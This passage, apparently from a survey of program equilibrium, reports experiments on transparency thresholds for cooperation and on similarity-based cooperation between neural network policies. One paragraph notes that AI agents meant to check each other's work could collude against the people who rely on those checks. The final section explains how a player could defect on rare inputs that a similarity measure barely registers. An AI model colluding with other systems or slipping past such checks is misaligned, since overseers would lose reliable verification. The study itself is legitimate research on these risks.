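H(B) is the initial uncertainty about the opponent, log₂ 8 = 3 bits, and I(B; S) is how much of it S removes on average. A signal that names the right program a third of the time, and otherwise names one of the other seven at random, removes about 7% of the uncertainty. If it is right 43% of the time, it removes about 14%.

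For each level of caution, the table shows the lowest transparency at which two programs in equilibrium always cooperate.

| Caution | Behavioral signal | Text signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14% | 7% |
| 0.6 | 29% | 20% |
| 0.7 | 44% | 37% |
| 0.8 | 48% | 57% |
| 0.9 | 66% | 79% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 100% |

More cautious programs need more information to cooperate, and at a caution of 1 any remaining doubt prevents full cooperation. Text signals support cooperation with less information than behavioral signals up to a caution of 0.7, but behavioral signals need less at 0.8 and 0.9. This reversal probably comes from which programs each distance places close together. Signals at the same transparency level can confuse different pairs of programs, and some confusions are harmless because both programs call for the same reply.

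Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations in which programs that earn more than average become more common. At and above the thresholds, every simulated population ended in full cooperation. Below them, populations ended in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges of the behavioral signal, where they kept cycling and their programs cooperated about 20% of the time. Mutual defection remained an equilibrium at every transparency level.

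#### Why the lesson is limited

The signals in this experiment are more reliable than a real assessor's would be. The behavioral distance comes from a program's moves against all eight possible opponents, so no behavior goes untested, and a player cannot disguise its program. Both players also know the complete list of programs. The thresholds would probably change with a different list. FairBot was the only program that appeared in every fully cooperative equilibrium at full transparency.

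The text distance is even harder to apply to weights. A few lines of source code have meaningful parts to compare, but two networks that behave identically can have completely different weights. The 7% threshold is therefore of little use for weight reading unless the evaluator accounts for such differences.

Some of the programs' moves also depend on whether certain proofs fit within the programs' length limit, which is an open question in logic. The table assumes they do not. If they do, high transparency still leads to cooperation, but there is no longer a single threshold, and when caution is high, cooperation is also possible in some ranges of low transparency.

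Duclaux and colleagues studied the question because cooperation is sometimes unwelcome. When AI agents are supposed to check each other's work, their cooperation may be collusion against the people who rely on the checks. In that setting, a designer would want to keep transparency below the threshold.

### Cooperation based on similarity

An assessor may not need to identify its opponent if it can tell how similar the two are. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* proves that a single number for how different the players are can support every outcome that Tennenholtz's theorem covers, even if that number can only be 0 or 1. The number is 0 only if both players have submitted the agreed policies. Each of these policies plays its part of the agreed outcome when the number is 0 and punishes the other player when it is 1.

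That proof allows the number to be designed for the outcome. For the experiments, the paper uses a measure that someone could actually calculate. Two policies π₁ and π₂ receive the same randomly drawn inputs, and the number is the average distance between their outputs plus some noise:

difference = average of d(π₁(y, x), π₂(y, x)) + noise.

Calculating the difference between two policies amounts to comparing two fingerprints taken with the same random probes. Each probe contains a situation x and a made-up value y for the difference, so the comparison covers how each policy would react to similar and dissimilar opponents. Using made-up values also avoids the regress, because no one needs to know the real difference before calculating it.

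#### A harder version of the dilemma

The game in these experiments replaces the moves "cooperate" and "defect" with two fixed functions. Each player's network outputs its own function, and the payoffs depend on how close that function is to each of the fixed ones. Mutual cooperation gives each player −1, and mutual defection gives −5. Because a network has to learn a complicated behavior to cooperate at all, it is unlikely to find cooperation by chance.

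In 26 runs, two networks started from random weights and took turns improving their own payoffs. They generally ended in mutual defection, with an average payoff of about −5.3. Cooperating with similar policies improves a network's payoff only if the opponent already does the same. Against an opponent that ignores how similar the two policies are, the best reply is to defect.

The paper then added a pretraining stage, in which each network learned to do well against a copy of itself and against randomly generated networks. The networks learned to cooperate when the difference was small and to defect when it was large. After pretraining, they took turns improving as before, and 26 of 28 runs ended in partial cooperation. Across all 28 runs, the average payoff was about −2.8, closer to the payoff for full cooperation than to the payoff for full defection. The two players' payoffs differed by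 0.04 on average.

For such games, the theory predicts that the best equilibria give both players the same payoff if the measure treats the players alike, is lowest between copies, and reveals little when it is high. By contrast, Tennenholtz's setting allows unequal equilibria, such as the one with payoffs of 0.5 and 2.5, and players who can read each other's full programs still have to agree on which equilibrium to play.

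#### Where a similarity number can fail

The pretrained networks cooperated almost fully at first, then partly unlearned cooperation as they kept improving against each other. They had also trained only against copies of themselves and random networks, which are easy to tell apart. A trained opponent that will defect may be much more similar to the assessor than a random network is, and the paper warns that its policies may cooperate with opponents that are too different from them.

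The number also depends on the inputs used to calculate it. If a player defects only on inputs that make up 1% of the sample, the average distance rises by at most 1% of its largest possible value, and noise may hide the change. If the real game consists mostly of such inputs, the player can defect almost undetectably. The sample therefore has to resemble the situations that will matter in the game.
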